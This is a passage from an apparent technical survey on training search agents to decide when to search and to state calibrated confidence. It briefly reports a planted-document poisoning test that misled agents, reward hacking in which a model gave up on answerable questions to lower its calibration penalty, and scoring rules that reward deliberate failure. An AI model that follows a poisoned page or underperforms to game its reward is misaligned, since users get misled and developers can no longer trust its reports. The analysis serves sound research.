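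Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, instead ask the model directly. Before each action during training, a separate prompt asks whether it can answer the question confidently, given what it has read so far. The belief score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". A search is consistent with a negative score, and an answer with a positive one. The reward is:

reward = correctness × (1 + 0.1 × share of actions consistent with the belief score)

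If the answer is right and two of three actions are consistent, the reward is about 1.07. A wrong answer gets 0, so the model gains nothing by confidently acting on a mistaken belief. When the researchers gave wrong answers the consistency bonus too, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%.

Without the bonus, the 3-billion-weight model made 2.14 searches per question and got 41.9% right. With it, the model made 1.60 searches and got 41.7% right, so the bonus cut searches by a quarter and barely changed accuracy. In the same setup, β-GRPO got 35.7% right with 2.15 searches.

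The bonus doesn't guarantee that the model's beliefs are accurate. The same weights produce the model's actions and its belief score, so training could in principle make the two consistent by changing the belief instead of the action. Another language model, used as a judge, found fewer premature answers than with a competing method (30.1% compared with 35.6%). But training barely improved how well the model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with AUROC rising from 59.5% to 60.2%.

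### AdaSearch

Lin and colleagues argue that a single reward for both answering and searching makes it hard for the model to learn which of the two it got wrong. AdaSearch therefore trains the two skills in consecutive stages, each using only a reward of 1 or 0.

In stage one, the model learns to answer both from memory and by searching. It attempts each training question ten times under a prompt that tells it to use only its own knowledge, and five times under a prompt that lets it search. GRPO compares attempts only with others made under the same prompt, so the higher success rate of searching can't train the model out of using its memory.

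In stage two, the model learns to choose between memory and search. The model from stage one first answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of these answers contain the expected one, the question gets the label "yes", meaning the model's knowledge is sufficient. Otherwise the label is "no". The model then trains to reason about whether its knowledge is sufficient and finish with "yes" or "no". It receives a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label. More answers per question make the labels more reliable, but even a single answer worked fairly well.

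The trained model first decides whether to answer a user's question from memory or to search. A program then gives it the question again with the prompt for the chosen method, but without the reasoning behind the choice. This extra step takes time, but the model searches less, so its average response was still 20% faster than Search-R1's.

Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with several alternatives on seven question sets. One alternative, decision shaping, adds 0.5 to the ordinary reward when the model's decision about whether to search matches a label from the untrained model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the expected one.

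| Method | Accuracy | Decision F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 23.1% | 23.1% as printed, about 36% when corrected | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 1.64 |
| Fee per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Decision shaping | 34.1% | 51.3% | 1.00 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7% | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 on this model, and 34% to 38% fewer across the models tested. It was also 2.1 points less accurate, so Search-R1 used about 27 more searches for each additional right answer. At $5 per thousand searches, those 27 cost about 13 cents. If search fees are the only cost, Search-R1 is the better choice when an additional right answer is worth more than that.

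Fewer searches also meant less exposure to malicious pages. When the researchers planted a harmful document in the results of the first search, it misled Search-R1 on 91.7% of questions and AdaSearch on 76.7%. AdaSearch was misled less often because it searched on only 80% of the questions, compared with 97% for Search-R1. When they did search, the document misled both models about 95% of the time.

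### What decision F1 measures

Decision F1 measures how well a model identifies the questions it can answer from memory. It combines precision, the share of questions the model chose not to search for that its memory could answer, with recall, the share of questions its memory could answer on which it didn't search:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

AdaSearch's precision was 45.1% and its recall 68.8%. It skipped the search on most of the questions it could answer from memory, but it also skipped it on many that it couldn't.

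The paper's F1 scores for models that never search are wrong. A 7-billion-weight model that Lin and colleagues trained without search answers everything from memory and is right 27.6% of the time. In their confusion matrix, it has 27.6% true positives, 72.4% false positives and no false negatives. Its precision is 27.6% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.276 × 1 ÷ 1.276, or about 43%. The paper reports the precision, 27.6%, as the F1. It makes the same error for the 3-billion-weight model, whose F1 is about 36% when recalculated for each question set and averaged, instead of the reported 23.1%.

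The correction reduces AdaSearch's lead over never searching from 31 points to 18. It doesn't affect the comparison with the other trained methods, but it shows that decision F1 is a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. Never searching scores about 36 points higher than Search-R1 on decision F1, although its accuracy is 15 points lower. Search-R1 scores almost zero because F1 gives no credit for necessary searches.

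Balanced accuracy is fairer because it averages the share of right decisions on questions that need a search and the share on questions that don't, so always searching and never searching both score 50%. AdaSearch still comes first with 76.3%, but decision shaping is only 2.3 points behind at 74.0%. IKEA scores 70.3% and the fee 69.7%.

AdaSearch has no clear lead over IKEA in accuracy and number of searches, the measures that affect users directly. In three further runs with some randomness in the wording, AdaSearch averaged 35.2% accuracy and IKEA 35.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. IKEA also made about a fifth fewer searches in the main test. Each method can also be compared with a random mix of Search-R1 and the model without search that makes the same number of searches. Such a mix would get about 33.0% right with AdaSearch's number of searches and 31.1% with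 IKEA's. AdaSearch beats its mix by about 3 points and IKEA beats its own by about 4. Decision F1 doesn't measure the searches IKEA saves by stopping earlier.

Under all these measures, a question also counts as needing a search whenever the model can't answer it correctly from memory, even if it couldn't answer correctly with a search either. In the cost rule's terms, they measure need but not utility.

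### When a search request means "I don't know"

If training penalizes a model for searching, the model should learn to search only when its confidence in answering from memory is low. *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models* (2025) uses this to teach abstention with a method called MASH. After training, a developer can remove the search engine and treat any attempt to search as a refusal to answer. The method doesn't require developers to label in advance which questions the model can answer from memory.

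With the simple fee described earlier, the model searches when its accuracy without search is below q × (1 − λ), so this also becomes the threshold for abstaining. If searching would be right 60% of the time and the fee is 0.2, the threshold is 48%. Lowering the fee raises the threshold, but never above 60%, the accuracy of search. That is too low when errors do serious harm. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold for abstaining was 80%.

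The reward also gives the model no reason to search instead of guessing when no search can find the answer, because q is then 0. Lin and colleagues tested their 3-billion-weight models on questions to which nobody knows the answer. The model trained with a simple search penalty tried to search on only 43.3% of them. If its search requests were treated as abstentions, it would still answer more than half of these questions. IKEA, which gives a small reward for failed searches, searched on 97.0%, and AdaSearch searched on all of them. MASH uses its own reward and training, so its results could differ from those of the simple penalty.

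An agent that still has its search engine has to decide, after reading the results, whether to abstain. None of the rewards described so far encourages abstaining, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess. Xie and colleagues found that more reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones.

Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, train a model to choose among four behaviors:

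| | Search results are good enough | Search results are not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is reliable | Combine both | Use memory |
| Memory is unreliable | Use the search results | Refuse to answer |

Memory counts as reliable if at least 60% of the model's unaided answers are right. A separate score measures whether the search results support an answer.

KbSD uses a second copy of the model as a teacher, because a reward for choosing the right behavior wouldn't show the model how to reach that choice. The teacher sees the reliability scores and the correct behavior, and writes out its reasoning. The student, which is the model being trained, sees only the question and learns to produce similar reasoning token by token. Training also rewards the student for accurate answers and for choosing the right behavior, and penalizes it for refusing an answerable question.

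Feng and colleagues measure the result with an "unreliability rate":

unreliability = 1 − (answer score + refusal rate)

The answer score is the average word overlap with the expected answers. Compared with an earlier method that used the same four behaviors but no teacher, KbSD reduced the rate from 64.3% to 47.6% for a 3-billion-weight model and from 58.0% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-weight model.

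This measure rewards refusals too much. A model that refused every question would have an answer score of 0 and a refusal rate of 100%, which would give it an unreliability of 0, the best possible score. A model with an answer score of 40% and a refusal rate of 12% has the same unreliability (48%) as one with an answer score of 10% and a refusal rate of 42%, though the first is far more useful. A better test would count refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

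KbSD didn't eliminate over-searching either. One question described a ship of the Royal Australian Navy and asked which organization the submarine HMAS AE1 belonged to. The model searched ten times before answering "the Royal Australian Navy", which was already in the question.

### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used models with 3 or 7 billion weights, and the largest had 14 billion. Larger models know more, so they could skip more searches, but these experiments don't show how well they would learn to do so. The small agents were also weak at difficult research. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require extensive searching, the 7-billion-weight MetaRAG model answered 3.5% correctly and Search-R1 answered 1.5%.

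The search engine usually covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the questions had fixed, short answers. This keeps training costs low and makes training repeatable, but it leaves out changing facts, one of the main reasons to search. A model trained on such data can learn to answer from memory when asked who runs a company, and then give an outdated name with no sign of doubt. When answers are graded by exact wording, training may also treat a question as unknown to the model because its correct answer is phrased differently from the answer key. AdaSearch reduces this problem by accepting any answer that contains the expected text.

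Finally, training fixes one trade-off between accuracy and searching in the model's weights. *CARE-PO* notes that with OTC, a developer who wants a different trade-off has to retrain the model. Changing AdaSearch's threshold for labeling a question "yes" also requires retraining, by repeating stage two. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8% and searches per question from 1.08 to 1.21. Constrained reinforcement learning can at least adjust the penalty for searching automatically to meet a chosen search budget. But the stakes for a user can change from one question to the next, and a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close the model was to choosing differently.

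## Does searching make a model's stated confidence less reliable?

Searching can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, but it also tends to make wrong answers less frequent, so overall calibration can improve or worsen. The clearest evidence that searching raises confidence in wrong answers comes from one small model. In larger models, calibration depends heavily on the quality of the search results and the difficulty of the questions.

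### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues designed the three-way comparison described earlier as a pilot study of confidence in a 3-billion-weight model. They measured the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a change in confidence. They did the same for mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs the model's Python code and returns the output. Percentages in brackets show accuracy on the full set.

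| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

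Searching raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, even when no page contains the answer, and the results don't flag wrong answers. The retrieved passages often repeat words from the question, which the model can mistake for evidence that its answer is right. The model may also treat its answer as checked because it searched. Faulty code can produce an error message, although code that runs without one can still compute the wrong thing.

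The explanation is plausible, but the pilot study doesn't test it, because the two tools were used for different tasks. Prompting the model to use code also made it less accurate on all three mathematics sets, so its confidence may have fallen because it used the tool poorly. Training also contributed. On Natural Questions, about two thirds of the rise in confidence came during reinforcement learning, after the model was already searching. Damani and colleagues' model became almost completely certain after outcome training without a search tool. But training to use code lowered confidence further, so outcome training can't explain the whole pattern.

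*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this more directly by varying how many of the passages given to a model supported the right answer. Models were very well calibrated when at least some passages supported it, and worse when none did. However, their confidence became more spread out when all the passages were unhelpful, so they did not treat any retrieved text as confirmation.

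### Why calibration can improve anyway

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly from memory and always states 85% confidence. With search, it answers 60 correctly and always states 95%. Searching shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 65 points to 35 and halves the number of confident wrong answers, from 80 to 40. But the model states each remaining wrong answer with more confidence, so users have less warning that it may be wrong.

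The pilot study supports the claim about confidence in errors, but it doesn't show that overall calibration worsened, because Xuan and colleagues give no ECE for the model without search. If the model was about as confident in its other wrong answers as in the shared ones, and at least as confident in its right answers, its ECE from memory would have been roughly 0.72 to 0.74 on Natural Questions and 0.67 to 0.70 on HotpotQA. After training with search, its ECE was 0.528 and 0.699, respectively. Search therefore probably improved calibration on Natural Questions and left it about the same on HotpotQA.

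A better search engine can have the same effect. The trained model answered 34.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.610. With a commercial web search, it answered 76.2% correctly. If it was never underconfident, its ECE with the web search was at most 0.238.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They gave each model the same 830 questions and 100,195 documents, but changed the search engine from one that matches keywords to a stronger one that compares meanings. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4% and its calibration error fell from 69.0% to 54.7%. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 36.1% and its calibration error fell from 22.0% to 12.8%. GPT-5's calibration error fell from 13.5% to 9.1%, so a search agent can be fairly well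 calibrated even on hard questions. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, because its calibration error rose from 12.6% to 16.8% even though it became more accurate.

Worse evidence makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) kept the questions in English but translated the documents into other languages. With the stronger search engine, accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points and calibration error rose, even though the agents generally searched more.

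These experiments show that the effect of searching on calibration varies with the quality of the search. They compare only good search with poor search, so they can't show how calibration changes when a model that had no search is given it.

### Calibration on hard browsing questions

Much of the concern about search and calibration comes from two benchmarks: BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Zhou and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's calibration error on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 59% without search to 65% with it. They say this matches the trend on BrowseComp.

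But DeepSeek-R1 probably became less confident when it searched. Assuming it was never underconfident, its average confidence (accuracy plus calibration error) was about 82% without search and 73% with it. Calibration error rose because accuracy fell more than confidence did. This result supports the claim that search can worsen overall calibration, but not that it inflates confidence.

The 2025 results are also a poor guide to newer models. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months. It introduces 544 harder questions, built from links between obscure Wikipedia pages. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about Korean topics. The table gives the average confidence of the three models that appear in both tests, estimated in the same way as for DeepSeek-R1.

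| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | K-BrowseComp | 45.7% | 31.9% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | LoHoSearch | 34.7% | 48% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | K-BrowseComp | 30.0% | 17.7% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LoHoSearch | 16.0% | 35% | 51% |
| GLM-5.1 | K-BrowseComp | 30.7% | 27.1% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | LoHoSearch | 12.8% | 58% | 71% |

All three models were less accurate on LoHoSearch than on K-BrowseComp, yet their estimated confidence was higher. Longer searches may have made them more confident, since K-BrowseComp allowed only ten searches per question. But the tests also differ in language, search engine and instructions, so this comparison can't show whether search length was the cause. Some LoHoSearch responses also stated no confidence level, which counts as 100% under the BrowseComp grading prompt.

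Models with similar accuracy differ widely in calibration. On LoHoSearch, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15.6% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 31%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 13.3% correctly and had a calibration error of 72%. The main results of *HyperBrowseComp*, a newer test by Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (October 2026), include a top accuracy of 31.7% but no calibration figures.

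Removing easy questions from a test can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If researchers remove 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy on the remaining 70 falls to 43%, while its confidence is still 60%. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in repeated trials. The distortion should be largest for models that succeed and fail on the same questions as that agent.

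Neither K-BrowseComp nor LoHoSearch tests the models without search, so they can't show whether searching causes the high calibration errors they report. The calibration table in *Look It Up* compares results with and without search, but its figures are inconsistent. There is good evidence that search agents are overconfident on hard questions, but much weaker evidence that searching causes this in large models. The pilot study's causal evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the effect changes with model size.

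Results from other tasks are mixed. In *TimeSeek* (2026), search improved forecasts about economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at assigning confidence categories to scientific claims from 48.7% to 89.3%. But assigning these categories is a different skill from judging one's own answers, and a model may do well just by finding a source that states how certain the claim is.

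### Using confidence to decide when to try again

Confidence that is far too high can still separate better answers from worse ones. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two open models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each BrowseComp answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 30.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was near zero when its confidence was below 70, 53% when it was between 90 and 94, and more than twice its overall accuracy when it was above 95. The prompt may have helped confidence track accuracy, because it told the models never to say they couldn't find an answer, which left low confidence as the only way to signal a failed search.

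BrowseConf uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether a question needs another attempt. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model starts again, up to ten times. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the program returns the answer with the highest confidence.

Ou and colleagues chose the threshold on separate questions. It is the lowest confidence at which the accepted answers are at least k% more accurate, in relative terms, than all answers together. If the model is right 30% of the time overall and k is 20, the accepted answers must be right at least 36% of the time. Because the threshold is based on measured accuracy, the stated confidence doesn't need to be a true probability.

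The table compares this with giving the model ten attempts at every question. Brackets show the average number of attempts.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-ZH | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 51.1% |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
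| Vote of ten, weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) | 53.3% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 41.3% (5.7) | 51.6% (2.3) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Retry with a different answer | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.0% (2.4) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Retrying from scratch roughly matched or beat the weighted vote with far fewer attempts. Telling the model to give a different answer each time usually helped a little more, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score on BrowseComp-ZH by about five points. The model's first answer on that benchmark was right about half the time, so the instruction probably made it replace some correct answers.

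Zhao and colleagues also found that confidence was useful for choosing among a model's attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a calibration error of 48% on LoHoSearch, but picking the most confident of its 16 answers raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of the questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs correcting before it can be read as a probability.

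### Why token probabilities mislead after a search

Token probabilities have another problem once search results are in the model's input. When the model copies a name from a retrieved page, that name gets a high probability whether or not it is the right one. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) call this copy inflation in *Beyond Confidence*. They studied DeepConf, which takes a vote among several attempts and gives more weight to those with higher token probabilities.

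The search model Tongyi-DeepResearch gave tokens that also appeared in its retrieved documents about 1.6 times the probability of other tokens, on average. In a typical attempt, 93% of tokens counted as copied, but that probably overstates real copying because a token counts if it appears anywhere in the retrieved text, even inside another word.

To test directly whether copying inflates the probabilities, the researchers removed the documents from the input and recalculated the probabilities of the same answers. The probabilities of copied tokens fell by about 20%, compared with 10% for other tokens. Copying does inflate the probabilities, but this test suggests the effect is smaller than the original difference.

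As a result, DeepConf gives attempts at the same question similar weights, and the vote becomes close to a simple majority. Even when all eight attempts were wrong, the average score was 87% of its highest level. Ignoring the copied tokens usually made the weights more varied, but in nine of ten tests it made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The copied tokens evidently also carried most of the useful information, perhaps because they include the names and dates that decide whether an answer is right.

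Kook and colleagues instead weight each attempt by how closely its written answer matches a document it retrieved:

weight = highest share of the answer's distinct words found in any one retrieved document

The calculation leaves out common function words and the model's reasoning. One example question asked which royal family someone's spouse was born into. Two attempts correctly answered "Nwoko" and had weights of 0.184 and 0.118. Five attempts named European royal families, with weights no higher than 0.071. DeepConf scored all seven between 6.46 and 6.75, with the two correct answers in the middle.

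On BrowseComp-Plus, this grounding weight raised Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy to 71.1%, compared with 65.7% for DeepConf and 62.0% for a simple majority. Most of the gain came from questions that only one or two of the eight attempts got right. On these, the grounding vote was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for DeepConf. Across five models and four question sets, grounding beat DeepConf in 18 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other two. But most comparisons use 150 questions or fewer, so a lead of 0.7 points can come from a single question.

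Stated confidence was often a good alternative to grounding as a voting weight. On BrowseComp, it worked better than token probabilities for all five models and matched or beat grounding for three of them. Across all 20 comparisons between the two, grounding did better in 13 and stated confidence in four.

Grounding also depends on the model writing a full report. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to give only a name, the grounding vote did no better than DeepConf. The weight measures only shared words, not whether a document supports the answer, so a planted page could raise the weight of any attempt that copied from it. Even without planted pages, the grounding vote passed over an available right answer on 26 questions. In 24 of them, the cause was a wrong attempt that had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

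## Can rewards teach a searching model to state honest confidence?

Adding a calibration term to the reward brings a search agent's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. But if the term is too strong, the agent can learn to give up on hard questions. The agents trained this way so far also seem to state mostly 0% or 100% confidence, which is closer to a yes-or-no verdict than a probability.

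### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Suppose a search finds nothing useful, and the model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training does nothing to correct a model that states 95% confidence in its guess.

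### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward as a penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
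|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true probability of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. With a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

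Under RLCR, a model that has probability p of being right, and states p as its confidence, earns an average reward of p². Raising p always increases this reward, but the increase is small when p is low. Going from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02, while going from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. A reward based only on correctness would add 0.10 in both cases. At a stated confidence of 0%, RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward. It therefore gives a model little reason to work on questions it rarely gets right.

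Some other proper scoring rules, such as log loss, can reward deliberate failure. At stated confidence q, log loss subtracts −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. A model with a 10% chance of being right that honestly states 10% would earn 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23 on average. If it gave an absurd answer with 0% confidence, it would earn 0. Deliberate failure scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Increasing the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that the calibration term is safe only if the penalty for a right answer never exceeds the penalty for a wrong one, at the same stated confidence, by more than the reward for being right. With the Brier score, this difference is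 at most 1, which equals RLCR's reward for a right answer, so RLCR just meets the condition.

### RLCR's results without search

The first row of the table shows results for the model described earlier that became almost certain of every answer. The researchers also trained the same starting model with RLCR on the same HotpotQA questions and paragraphs. The last two columns show averages over six question sets not used in training.

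| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Same model, confidence from token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

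RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower average confidence, since a constant confidence of 62% would score about 0.24. AUROC also rose, which shows that the model learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better. Those probabilities were far too high, but isotonic regression on held-out questions might have corrected them without retraining the model. The main comparison doesn't include this.

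RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. When the RLCR model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

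### Applying the reward to search agents

After finding in a pilot study that search raised confidence in wrong answers, Xuan and colleagues added calibration rewards to the Search-R1 training setup, a method they call Calibration Agentic RL. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions. The weight multiplies the Brier penalty.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
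| Right or wrong (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| MASH (fees for searching) | 43.4% | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.612 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With the full Brier penalty, the model had the lowest calibration error but lost almost half its accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues call reward hacking. The model appears to have done this by stating only 0% or 100% confidence. ECE and the Brier score are identical in that case, because both equal the share of answers for which the confidence was wrong. Combined with the AUROC, the figures fit a model that stated 100% on about 31% of the questions and got 71% of those right, and stated 0% on the other 69% and got almost none of those right. Some of these zeros may be responses without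 a readable confidence.

Some of those questions were answerable, since plain Search-R1 must have got at least one in six right. But under RLCR, a model that answers with a one-in-six chance of being right, and honestly states that confidence, earns an average of only 0.03, barely more than the 0 for giving up. The larger Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation too. With the full penalty, it did not lose accuracy on Natural Questions, where plain Search-R1 was right 61.1% of the time. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 40.7% for plain Search-R1.

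For some users, the less accurate 3-billion-weight model would still be better. If they ignore every answer with 0% confidence, they get 21 fewer right answers and 48 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with Search-R1. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 0.44 times the benefit of a right one.

Reducing the weight of the Brier penalty restores the incentive to try. With weight w, a model that states its true probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p − w × p × (1 − p). The slope of this reward with respect to p is 1 − w + 2wp, so at w = 1/3 it is never below 2/3, even on the hardest questions. Stating p is still the best choice. The model trained this way was slightly more accurate than Search-R1, and its ECE was 0.22 lower.

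### The margin-separated reward

Xuan and colleagues also designed a reward that separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin:

- right answer: 1 + a × [1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −b × q²

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. The expected reward is highest when:

q = a × p ÷ [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

This equals p for every question only if a = b. A model with a 50% chance of being right should state 67% if a is twice b, and 33% if b is twice a. The January 2026 preprint reports only that both coefficients are positive, which isn't enough to tell whether the reward favored honest confidence.

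If the coefficients are equal, the margin-separated reward is the weighted Brier reward in another form:

margin-separated reward = (1 + a) × [correctness − a ÷ (1 + a) × (q − correctness)²]

With a = b = 1/2, this reward is exactly 1.5 times the reward with a Brier weight of 1/3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the factor of 1.5 would change only the relative size of the penalty for incorrect formatting. The reward with a weight of 1/3 already strictly separates right and wrong answers, which Xuan and colleagues conclude is essential, because a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. The small differences in results between the two rewards must therefore come from the choice of coefficients or from variation between training runs.

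The margin-separated reward raised accuracy by 2.4 points over Search-R1 and cut ECE by 0.225, of which the accuracy gain can explain only about 0.02. Yet the model's Brier score of 0.303 is worse than the 0.248 it would get by always stating 45.5%, its average accuracy. The same is true of all three models the researchers trained, on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Their confidence helps to rank answers but is too extreme to use as a probability.

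Other researchers have tried to improve calibration and accuracy without trading one for the other. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for being more confident when its reasoning so far is more likely to lead to a correct answer, without requiring a specific confidence value. As the weight of this reward rose tenfold, accuracy on a set of competition math problems stayed between 48% and 50%, and ECE stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

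*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calculates separate GRPO advantages for the answer and the confidence. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the share of attempts at the question that were right and the result of this particular attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty is the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule for such an average. Suppose 70% of attempts are right, the two numbers have equal weight and the model can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one, and the average penalty is lowest if the model always states 85%. If the distance were squared, the average penalty would be lowest at 70%.

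### New questions and live web search

Xuan and colleagues tested the agents on SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training, first with the Wikipedia copy and then with a commercial web search. Each cell compares Search-R1 with the agent trained with the margin-separated reward.

| Model | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: ECE | Live web: accuracy | Live web: ECE | Live web: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
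| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |

ECE also improved on new questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. With live search, ECE improved much less for the two Qwen2.5 models, because better search had already reduced Search-R1's calibration error. AUROC fell for two of the three models, so their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

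The type of error also seems to have changed. If the 3-billion-weight model again stated only 0% or 100% confidence, its live-search figures imply that about 13% of its answers were right but given 0% confidence, while only 4% were wrong but given 100%. The model learned when to state low confidence while searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its confidence apparently didn't rise when the search engine improved. A developer who changes the search engine should therefore measure calibration again.

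### Answering only above a threshold

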